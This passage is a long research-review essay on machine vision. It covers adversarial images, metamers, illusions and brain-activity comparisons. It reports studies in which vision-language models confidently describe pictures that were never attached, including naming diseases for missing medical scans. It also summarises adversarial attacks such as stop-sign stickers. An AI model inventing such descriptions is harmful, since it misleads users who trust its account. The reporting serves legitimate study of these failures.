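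As a picture passes through the layers, the network discards more and more information, so a wider range of pictures would produce the same response. This loss need not make the network unlike a person. If it discarded only what people also disregard when they name an object, such as position or lighting, the metamers of a dog picture might look very different from the original and still look like a dog.

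People saw the metamers and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers made from early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and for most networks people could recognise them fully. Recognition declined for later layers and came close to guessing for the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten networks in the main comparison, including five trained on larger image collections, and also with networks trained without labels.

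Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks rely less on texture, did not make metamers easier for people to recognise. Every variant of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried did make them easier to recognise, but training with random changes of equal size did not. Even so, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural pictures, and their scores were probably higher than they would have been in free naming because they had only 16 options to choose from.

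The benefit of adversarial training doesn't seem to come from robustness itself. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. So a developer who makes a network resistant to perturbations can't assume it ignores the same things people do.

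Other networks were also poor at recognising the metamers of ordinarily trained networks, and those they did recognise tended to be ones that people recognised too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, so networks differ in how they see from each other as well as from people. Individual people might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can yet compute a person's metamers in the same way, because that would require detailed access to the brain's responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that the peculiarities are unavoidable, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

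Failing the test shows that the layer discards something people need to recognise the object. Passing it would prove little, because a program that only copied its input from layer to layer would produce perfectly recognisable metamers.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments to test whether people can predict how a network will label fooling images. If they can, the images are not wholly meaningless to them. The five sets of images were Nguyen's patterns and static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small disturbance near one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface, such as an orange that a network labels a power drill. In most of the experiments people had to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label, but in one they simply said what they would call the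 picture.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average, which gives a very different impression.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
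|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns: name the picture from 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static: match one of eight pictures to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Disturbed photographs: two options | 87% | 73% | 50% |
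| Objects with misleading surfaces: two options | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses should match the network about once. Anyone who matched it at least twice counted as above chance, and so did half of those who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance by this method. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on even half of the pictures.

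Agreement was still about five times what guessing would give, so people clearly picked up something in the images. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour or curvature to rule out unlikely labels. AlexNet labelled one picture of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". Among random labels, "volcano" might be the only plausible choice, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp can have a bright curve too. When the researchers offered people options like these for ten of the patterns, agreement was 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. With random alternatives, it was 49.8%. The network had chosen its label with over 99% confidence even though it could have chosen any of the competing labels.

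The choice of pictures mattered as much as the choice of labels. For each of ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues took the fooling images that people had judged most and least like the object. People agreed with the network well above chance on the first set but below chance on the second, though the network's confidence was the same for both. The researchers also used a standard method to make new images that looked like static. Agreement on these was at chance, and no single image stood out.

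Because networks might also disagree with one another about such pictures, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike. Any two of the networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the labels were competitive.

Zhou and Firestone had not claimed that people would recognise these pictures unprompted. They suggested that a classifier cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it looks to be. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, whereas a classifier can only pick the label that fits best. On this view, "the network sees a bagel" is misleading because "sees" implies that the network takes the image to be a bagel. This suggestion fits the golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel", which does look more like a bagel than a pinwheel.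 It doesn't help with the new static images, in which people found no resemblance.

Intuition can therefore help people predict a network's mistakes by ruling out labels that have nothing in common with the picture. It is much less useful for identifying the label the network chose. With 48 labels to choose from, people guessed wrong about nine times in ten.

### Perturbations that sway people

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda, and thought the limits of the eye might be enough to explain why. But researchers at Google have found that perturbations designed for machines can influence people. In a 2018 study, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people perturbed pictures for 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two labels. According to Dujmović and colleagues, people became slightly more likely to choose the label the perturbation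 favoured, but their accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points. Elsayed's team passed the pictures through a model of the human retina when computing the perturbations, which probably made the perturbations more effective on people.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) first repeated this kind of test by briefly showing pictures to 38 people. Each colour value could change by up to 32 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, they added the same perturbations upside down, which keeps their strength but removes most of their effect on networks. People made four to nine percentage points more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. However, colour changes this large could have covered up useful details, so the result doesn't establish that people were responding to the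 intended label.

In the next three experiments, people could look for as long as they liked. They saw two differently perturbed versions of one picture side by side and answered a question such as "Which is more cat-like?" The picture might show an omelette or a vase, so its subject didn't help them answer. The largest change to any pixel value ranged from 2 to 16 steps.

Each experiment had nearly 400 participants. On average, they chose the version that the networks favoured between 53% and 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was reliable even at two steps. In one experiment, the researchers asked about both target labels for the same pair, for instance which version looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, which would not have happened if they had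 simply been choosing the sharper or less distorted picture.

The effect was much larger on networks than on people. With changes of at most two steps, people in that experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to compute the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time. In a separate test, people made relatively few errors when classifying the pictures, even with changes of 16 steps. Elsayed and Mozer's (2024) plain-language account of the work, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, adds that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

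Perturbations computed for a transformer-style network swayed people more than those computed for a convolutional one. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines of the original object. People's preferences also correlated weakly with the difference in edge strength between the two pictures (0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

These perturbations are therefore not meaningless to people, but their effect is small. They shifted two choices in a hundred when people were forced to choose between near-identical pictures, which is a much weaker effect than making someone mistake a vase for a cat. In ordinary circumstances, barely noticeable changes still don't alter people's answers, but they can change the answers of networks trained in the usual way.

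### Real features or artefacts

One explanation of why perturbations carry over between networks, and to a small extent to people, is that they alter something informative in the picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this idea. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

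E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E stands for the average over all pictures. A useful feature is robust if this remains true after the most harmful change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Other useful features are non-robust, meaning that they help with ordinary pictures but an attacker can reverse them with a small change. The sum of many faint pixel differences in the linear example could be one such feature. Because training rewards only the right label, we can expect a network to learn non-robust features too.

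To test whether non-robust features are informative, the researchers made a set of training pictures that look wrongly labelled. For example, they took a picture of a dog, perturbed it until a network labelled it "cat", and recorded "cat" as its correct label. They then trained a new network only on thousands of such pictures. A person would see no sensible connection between these pictures and their labels.

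The researchers tried this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. A network trained on the original pictures reached 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, they always moved a given class to the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". If the new network had learned what dogs visibly look like, it would have labelled real dogs "cat" and done worse than guessing, but it was right 43.7% of the time. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the new network scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the stricter version. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also predicts the labels of real photographs.

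This also explains why perturbations transfer from one network to another. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint but informative patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one network often reverses it for others.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every perturbation works this way. Preetum Nakkiran made perturbations that did not transfer between networks and that a new network could not learn to classify from. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two types. They trained four more copies of the network they attacked, each with different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changed the copies' answers, they inferred that it had altered a feature of the data. If it left the copies largely unaffected, they called it an adversarial bug, meaning a flaw specific to the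 attacked network.

With an ordinarily trained network, a sizeable share of the weakest successful perturbations were bugs, while most of the stronger ones altered features. The types also behaved differently when the researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the pictures. Pictures made by a standard attack kept the wrong label 95% of the time, while those designed not to transfer went back to the right label 86% of the time. Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between the types, but their results are hard to reconcile with any explanation that covers only one type.

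The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that many of these patterns predict labels but questions whether they are therefore real features of the things in the picture. They could be artefacts, by which Buckner means useful by-products of how a system processes its input. For example, we can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light came from, but the flare was not in the scene and depends on the lens as well as the light. Similarly, a pattern might be informative only because of how deep networks transform pictures.

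Buckner also warns against calling a pattern an artefact just because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that we can't. To judge whether a pattern is an artefact, Buckner proposes looking for it with quite different methods and checking whether we can use it to intervene in the world as well as to predict.

Crawford's test only partly meets the first of these demands, because copies of one design could all produce the same artefact. Ilyas and colleagues came closer, because networks of several designs could learn from the mislabelled pictures, though all of them were deep networks. The Google experiments seem to me more telling, because the perturbations pushed people's choices the same way even though human vision works differently in many respects. At least some of these patterns are therefore unlikely to be artefacts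 of deep networks alone. However, the effect on people was so small that much of what influences the networks could still be an artefact of their kind.

The answer affects how we should describe a network's mistakes. If a perturbation adds real but faint evidence of a cat, a network that answers "cat" weights that evidence far more heavily than a person would. If the pattern is an artefact, the network is responding partly to a product of its own processing. In either case, saying that the network "sees a cat" would give a listener false expectations.

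### How robust image models are now

Networks trained in the ordinary way are still easy to fool. Adversarial training remains a standard defence, but *Ignition Phase* (2025) notes that it commonly lowers accuracy on natural pictures. We would expect this from Ilyas and colleagues' account, since a network that can't use non-robust features loses information that helps with such pictures.

In the 2026 experiments, an adversarially trained network was right on 61.6% of perturbed pictures when no value could change by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Crawford and colleagues also tested a shortcut that Ilyas and colleagues had proposed, which was to train an ordinary network on pictures already altered to keep mainly robust features. That network was right on 2.0% of pictures at the same strength of attack. Crawford and colleagues found that the altered pictures still contained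 non-robust features, which would explain the network's low accuracy.

The 61.6% figure comes from a single network, and the paper's experiments use fairly small, older designs, so it doesn't show the best that current models can do. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that larger training sets improve resistance to several kinds of attack in both convolutional networks and transformers. But more data has not been shown to remove the problem, and a robustness score applies only to the kind and size of change tested. Crawford's adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, but they also failed when the perturbations were strong enough to alter the features they relied on.

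The faintest perturbations may not be the main concern for a camera in the street. Zhou and Firestone pointed out in 2019 that a slight rotation or rescaling usually undid a panda-style perturbation, and that attacks on real objects tended to need a visible pattern. Buckner describes two such attacks, one using stickers that made a network read a stop sign as a yield sign, and the other using patterned glasses that made a network identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. The newer results suggest that rotation is a weaker safeguard, at least against stronger perturbations, since most of Crawford's standard ones survived it. People can see the stickers and the glasses, but they would not expect either to change what the sign says or who the man is.

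## Models that answer questions about pictures

Unlike an image classifier, a vision-language model can answer without receiving a picture, because it produces text one piece at a time and the question alone makes some answers likelier than others. We therefore can't assume that its answer depends on the image, which is the most basic thing we expect when we say that a model "sees".

### Descriptions of missing pictures

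Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested this expectation by asking models about pictures without attaching any. Their 200 questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, number plates and paintings, and nothing in the wording revealed that a picture was missing. They had GPT-5 read each answer, and counted it as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed doubt.

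The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. Gemini 3 Pro gave the text of a Texas number plate and said that a crowd contained exactly 98 people.

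The researchers tested the models through the programming interfaces that software developers use. The ordinary chat apps detected a missing picture more often, but they produced mirages at similar rates when the researchers added a line saying that the message had one attachment. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

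A sighted person asked about a missing picture would ask where it was. Someone whose upload has failed may therefore assume that the model would mention it, and mistake an invented description for a real one. These inventions can also be alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The model named a disease more often than it reported nothing wrong or gave no diagnosis.

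### How much accuracy survives without images

To measure how well models do on existing tests without the pictures, Asadi and colleagues defined a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

They calculated it for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3) on six widely used benchmarks, which are standard question sets for comparing models. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top.

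In a made-up example, a model answers 72% of a set of four-option questions correctly with images and 54% without them. Its mirage score is 54/72, or 75%. But random guessing would get 25% right in either condition, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the score to 29/47, or about 62%.

Neither percentage is the share of questions on which the model ignored the picture. Out of 100 questions, the 54 that the model got right without images may not all be among the 72 that it got right with them. Adding the images could have corrected as few as 18 answers, or as many as 46 while making 28 others wrong. Even when an answer is right both times, the model may have used the picture when it had one. A high mirage score shows that many of the questions can be answered without the images, so high accuracy on them is poor evidence that a model used its images.

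Lucky guesses raise the mirage score most when questions have few options. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about radiology images. A model with 80% accuracy on it would have a mirage score of 62.5% if it guessed at random whenever the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options, Gemini 3 Pro was right 44.6% of the time without images and 81.0% with them. Correcting for chance lowers its mirage score from 55% to 35%. Asadi and colleagues did not make this correction, so their averages overstate how much the models gained from the text.

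The text did reveal a lot about the answers, though. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA collection. On questions it hadn't been trained on, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in the questions and options that the radiologists had no chance to study. Its score reflects a flaw in the test and is not evidence of how well the model would do with a patient's X-ray.

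Models may also use such patterns more when they answer as if the picture were there. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, and on MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects. They infer that guessing and answering from a mirage are two different modes. They may be right, but they tested only one model this way, and the added instruction also asked it to explain its choice, which could have changed its answers. Asking a model to guess can therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without the picture.

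The researchers' remedy, called B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. Lucky guesses could account for much of that. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. The remaining questions are also unusual because the wording of many suggests a wrong answer. Even with the images, GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of the remaining microscopy questions correctly, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating the new accuracies as absolute measures.

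Questions can be written from the start to require the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about pictures and silent video clips, which models had to answer in their own words. The best of 25 models, GPT-6-astra, answered 53.6% correctly, but only 6.6% when the researchers withheld the pictures and clips, a mirage score of 12%. Its answers on this test clearly depended on what it was shown. But it still sometimes invented visual details to support a guess, so mirages had not disappeared by October 2026.

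### Using a picture that is there

A model that can guess an answer without an image might still use the image when it has one, so removing the image doesn't show how the model normally answers. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, for signs of whether they were using the image. They compared each model's answers to the same question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if it agreed with the other answer and used much the same words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, said that it couldn't answer.

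They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they paired two wordings of the same question about the same image, one that had produced a mirage-like answer and one that had not. On radiology questions, a simple probe classified 75% of Ovis's answers and 72% of Qwen's correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 97% and 96%. On questions from all the benchmarks combined, Qwen's figures fell to 61% for the simple probe and 77% for the probe that used differences.

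The activity therefore carries information about the label, but the label is only an indirect measure of whether the model ignored the image. A model that looks at the image can give the same answer as one that relies on prior knowledge, as with the number of legs on an ordinary dog. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it develops internal activity as though it had received an image with the relevant content. Rewriting the questions might prevent the first kind but not the second. They have not tested this hypothesis by altering the activity.

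### Judgements that people find trivial

A model can use an image and still misjudge things in it that almost any sighted adult would get right. The Auckland tests, in which models named a bear from its silhouette but struggled to match blobs, measured such failures against clinical standards. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave 51 tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024. They counted a score as a deficit if it was more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. If scores follow a bell curve, about one healthy adult in 44 scores that low.

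On the 50 tests with suitable human data, GPT-4o and Claude each had deficits on 18 and Gemini on 16. When people score almost perfectly on a test, the standard deviation is small, so a few mistakes can be enough for a "deficit". But some failures were much worse, with all three models scoring below chance at matching shapes whose contours were hidden or partly covered. On average, the models slightly outperformed people at recognising objects, but did much worse at comparing simple features such as the lengths and directions of lines.

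Neurologists would expect the reverse. In the University of Auckland's account, Katherine Storrs says that selective problems in people usually affect complex things like faces. A person with the models' results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow brain damage, but most people with that condition also have trouble recognising objects. Storrs suggests that the models' training partly explains their unusual profile. Captions often name the objects in a picture but rarely give the exact size and position of its lines.

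Other researchers found similar weaknesses with even plainer pictures. *Vision Language Models are Blind*, by a team from Auburn University and the University of Alberta, tested four leading models on seven tasks, such as counting the places where two lines cross. The models struggled with the tasks, which the team thought "absurdly easy for humans", according to TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* (2024). The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now more than two years old.

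A later model could pass such tests and still fail to combine what it found in different parts of a picture. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on comparing two images, jumping from one clue to the next and following a continuous line. Even models that had done well on earlier tests of simple vision failed, and on two versions of the tasks they barely beat chance. Solving line-crossing puzzles therefore doesn't show that a new model can trace a cable across a photograph.

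Prior knowledge can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Vo and colleagues, who made the five-legged wolf test, also added a third leg to pictures of birds, and the five models from 2025 counted the legs correctly only 1% of the time. Birds' legs are thin, so the models may have failed to detect some of them. But the details of logos and flags are easy to make out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored only 2% on altered shoe and car logos and 10% on flags with the wrong number of stars or stripes. The models relied largely on what these things normally look like.

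People also notice at once what they could do in a place. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) compared how more than 2,000 people and 18 models described 40 unpublished photographs. The newer models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models came close to people in naming the scene and its main objects, but differed more when asked what one might do there, how to guide a blind person through it or where to sit down. Rewording the instructions did not remove this gap, and the newer models were no closer to people than the older ones.

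Rosenberg and colleagues measured how close a model's description was to the range of human ones, so a model could have scored lower for choosing an unusual but sensible seat. Their explanation, similar to Storrs's, is that people seldom write down what is obvious to anyone with a body. The researchers found little such language in collections of captions. They suspect that no amount of pictures and text would teach a model these things, but a gap that persists in 2025 models can't establish that.

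### Illusions, real and apparent

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we have measured them. A model could give the human answer to a famous illusion like this just by recognising the figure, because such figures appear all over the internet with explanations attached. This makes them a weaker test of whether a model sees as we do than they seem.

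In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested models on pictures that resemble illusions but contain none, such as lines that look crooked and are, or circles that look different in size and are. Many models of the time treated them as illusions anyway. A person who knew the original figures might make the same mistake at a glance, but could correct it by looking more carefully.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried to separate recognition of an illusion from the effect of the picture. Watanabe made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. Some drawings contained the illusion, some reversed it so that the other line should look longer, and some left out the parts that cause it. Watanabe also varied the question, asking either which line "is actually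 longer" or which "looks longer". One version told the model that the lines were equal, then asked which looked longer even so.

For illusions with two sides, such as the two lines, the measure was

D = n(illusion) / (n(illusion) + n(other))

where n(illusion) is the number of answers that name the side people would choose and n(other) the number that name the opposite side. A model that always says "top" gets 0.5, because the reversed drawings move the illusion to the other line. A value well above 0.5 means that the answers follow the parts of the picture that cause the illusion. For yes/no illusions, Watanabe compared the answers with those for drawings that lacked these parts.

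| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the fact | Illusion answers when told the truth and asked how it looks | Illusions in which the answers followed the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, without written reasoning | 13% | 71% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, with reasoning | 3% | 81% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, without reasoning | 0.4% | 89% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.6% | 87% | 16 of 25 |

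The words "even so" may prompt the model to name a side, which inflates the values in the third column, but they can't explain why the answers changed when the drawing was reversed. With reasoning allowed, Sonnet had a D of 0.85 after being told the truth. It also tended to accept a false statement about which side was larger when the drawing contained no illusion, but mostly contradicted the statement when the illusion favoured the other side. In these cases, the image clearly affected the answer.

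Recognition still explains some of the results. Both models nearly always reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure where people would see none, because the notched discs faced outwards. They also said that two patterns moved or shimmered after Watanabe had removed the features that cause those effects. Someone who tested only the original figures would have counted all of these responses as human-like illusions.

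The models answered correctly when asked for the physical fact, so it would be wrong to expect an illusion to mislead them about length or brightness. It remains unclear what a model is reporting when asked how something "looks". Watanabe points out that it may have learned how people describe such drawings. Researchers can't settle this from the answers alone, which is one reason to compare activity inside networks with recordings from primates.

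### Failing to see, to know or to infer

When a model answers a question about a picture wrongly, the error may have arisen after it recognized what the picture shows, even though people often say that the model "didn't see" something. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check this for questions that require outside knowledge. In one example, a model shown a pale tussock moth wrongly answered that it was native to the east coast of North America. When the researchers asked whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth, the model answered yes, so the error seems to have come after recognition.

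The researchers turned this into a series of tests. A model passed the recognition test if it accepted the correct name and rejected three wrong ones of the same general type. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked the question again with the name included. A right answer meant that the model had the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the picture, while a wrong one suggested that it lacked the fact.

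The researchers used Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They first removed any question that one of these models could answer from a blank white image, which also guards against the mirage problem. The ranges below show how often each kind of failure occurred across the four models.

| Failure | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
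| Did not reliably recognise the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognised it but was wrong even when given its name | 37–38% | 51–64% |
| Recognised it and was right once given its name | 14–21% | 13–21% |

On these clear photographs, most errors came after recognition. Some may still be failures to see, however, because the wrong names in the recognition test were chosen at random within a type. A model could reject three other mammals without being able to tell a badger from a similar species, and the question might require that distinction. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test while representing the subject too coarsely to answer the question.

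The last kind of failure is the hardest to foresee from human experience. A person who recognises Tom Cruise in a photograph and knows when he was born can give the man's birth date. The models sometimes couldn't until the question included his name. Earlier studies that looked inside such models suggest that recognition happens too late in the sequence of layers for the model to then recall the fact. Asking the model to name the person before answering can help.

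In larger and newer models, Guo and colleagues found that more of the errors came from perception. They asked about things that a picture implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two others or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, almost 40 percentage points more than GPT-6-astra. The researchers attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models to perception, 41% to "latent inference" (working out things that aren't visible), and 5% to reasoning.

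These shares depend heavily on how one classifies the errors. Perception errors included misidentifying an object or person and misjudging which way something faced or whether it would fit. The largest single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. The researchers counted this as latent inference, though most people would call it failing to see. Counting it as perception would raise the share of perception errors to 74%.

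Guo and colleagues rejected any question that a close-up would answer at once, so their figures are weak evidence of how often models fail at plain recognition. Unlike Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, they did not change the picture or question to check each cause. In most of the failures Guo and colleagues found, the model had started from a wrong or incomplete reading of the scene. This counts against the common assumption that when a model writes pages of reasoning and still fails, its logic must be at fault.

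### What newer models, tools and longer reasoning have changed

Some of the largest gaps have narrowed within a year. *BabyVision* (2026) introduced 388 questions of 22 kinds that children aged 3 to 12 can solve with little or no language, such as telling similar shapes apart and following a line. In August 2026, Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen3.8-27B, published scores for several models with and without a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs while answering a question. NVIDIA gives a similar figure for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

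| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |

Qwen3.8-27B scored 37 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B. The two models have the same number of weights and neither used tools, so neither size nor tools explains the gain. The code interpreter then added another 20 points. Models can now do these puzzles, although the best in the table still fail about one question in seven.

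A model that writes a program to trace a line may get the right answer in a very different way from a child. This hardly matters to someone who only needs the answer, but the same model may do much worse in an app that doesn't let it run code, and a user who is told that the model "sees" has no reason to expect this. When the test came out, drawing the answer was even harder for models. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the image generator Nano Banana Pro solved 18.3% of a version in which models had to draw their solutions, and every generator failed completely on mazes.

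Models have also become better at counting altered objects, as Qwen3.8-27B's score on the test by Vo and colleagues showed. Newer models are improving on the questions by Guo and colleagues too, though not yet by as much. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, while GPT-6-sol scored 31.2% and GPT-6.1-sol scored 46.6%. In both pairs, the newer model wrote considerably less reasoning per question, so longer reasoning can't explain the improvement.

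Giving a model more time to reason has mixed effects. When Guo and colleagues raised GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum, its scores rose by 3 to 16 points on ten of their eleven question types. On the eleventh, which asks whether someone could reach or get through to something, its score stayed at 22%. For Opus 5.5, more effort raised scores on six types and lowered them on four.

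Some models did much better with tools. On a subset of 388 questions, the researchers ran models inside coding programs that let them inspect a picture repeatedly, such as by zooming in. Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% inside Claude Code, where it typically took about 70 steps. The highest score was 59.3%, from GPT-6-astra inside Codex, which is far below people's score on the full set.

Looking again mainly reduced errors such as missed cues and misidentified objects. Errors in which a model took two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space barely fell, from 102 to 101. Guo and colleagues explain that zooming into a flat image can't recover lost depth. But people got 94.9% of the physical and spatial questions right from the same flat images, so the images must contain enough clues to depth for someone who knows how to use them.

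## What measurements inside networks show

A model's answers can't establish whether it processes an illusion as people do. Tests of answers also cover only the pictures someone has tried, but if a network worked internally much as we do, we could expect it to behave like us on new pictures too. Researchers can look inside a network by using a program to record the activity of every unit for any picture. They have used such recordings to compare networks with brains and to name individual units, as in "dog neuron".

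### Predicting brain activity from a network

Most comparisons concern inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a part of the primate brain that is important for recognising objects. Researchers record how neurons there respond to hundreds of pictures and run the same pictures through a network. For each neuron, they then look for a weighted sum of the network's activity that matches its responses:

ŷ(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x) + b

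Here ŷ(x) is the neuron's predicted response to picture x, and a₁(x) to aₙ(x) are the activities of the units in one layer. A program chooses the weights w and the constant b that bring the predictions closest to the recorded responses. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* explains that researchers allow this fitting because the network may arrange similar information differently from the brain. They then test the formula on pictures left out of the fitting and report how much of the variation in the neuron's responses it explains.

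A network's activity can fit a neuron's responses well even when the two arise from different processes. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second when a picture contains the outline of a cat and 5 times otherwise, while a network unit has an activity of 1 for cat fur and 0 for anything else. In ordinary photographs the outline and the fur occur together, so the formula ŷ = 15a + 5, where a is the unit's activity, predicts every response exactly. For a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, the formula predicts 5 times a second, but the neuron fires 20 times.

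*System identification of neural systems* (2023) tested the method on a case with a known answer. The researchers put an artificial network in place of the brain, fitted several candidate networks to its activity, and checked whether the candidate with the same design scored highest, which it did not always do. When ResNet-18 stood in for the brain, the scores favored CORnet-S, a network with internal loops that ResNet-18 lacks. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with brain scans of people looking at 62 objects and found that all nine could predict the scans well after training and fitting. A high score is therefore weak evidence of which design is closest to the brain.

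Using a network to control a neuron's firing is a harder test of the network than using it to predict the firing. In work described in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a conference abstract, researchers recorded the responses of neurons in five macaques to about 1,000 photographs and fitted ten networks to them overnight. They then used each network to alter pictures in ways intended to make the neuron fire at a chosen rate. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models that had seemed equally good at prediction differed when used to produce pictures for 11 firing rates, some far outside the neuron's usual range.

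### More accurate networks, poorer models of the brain

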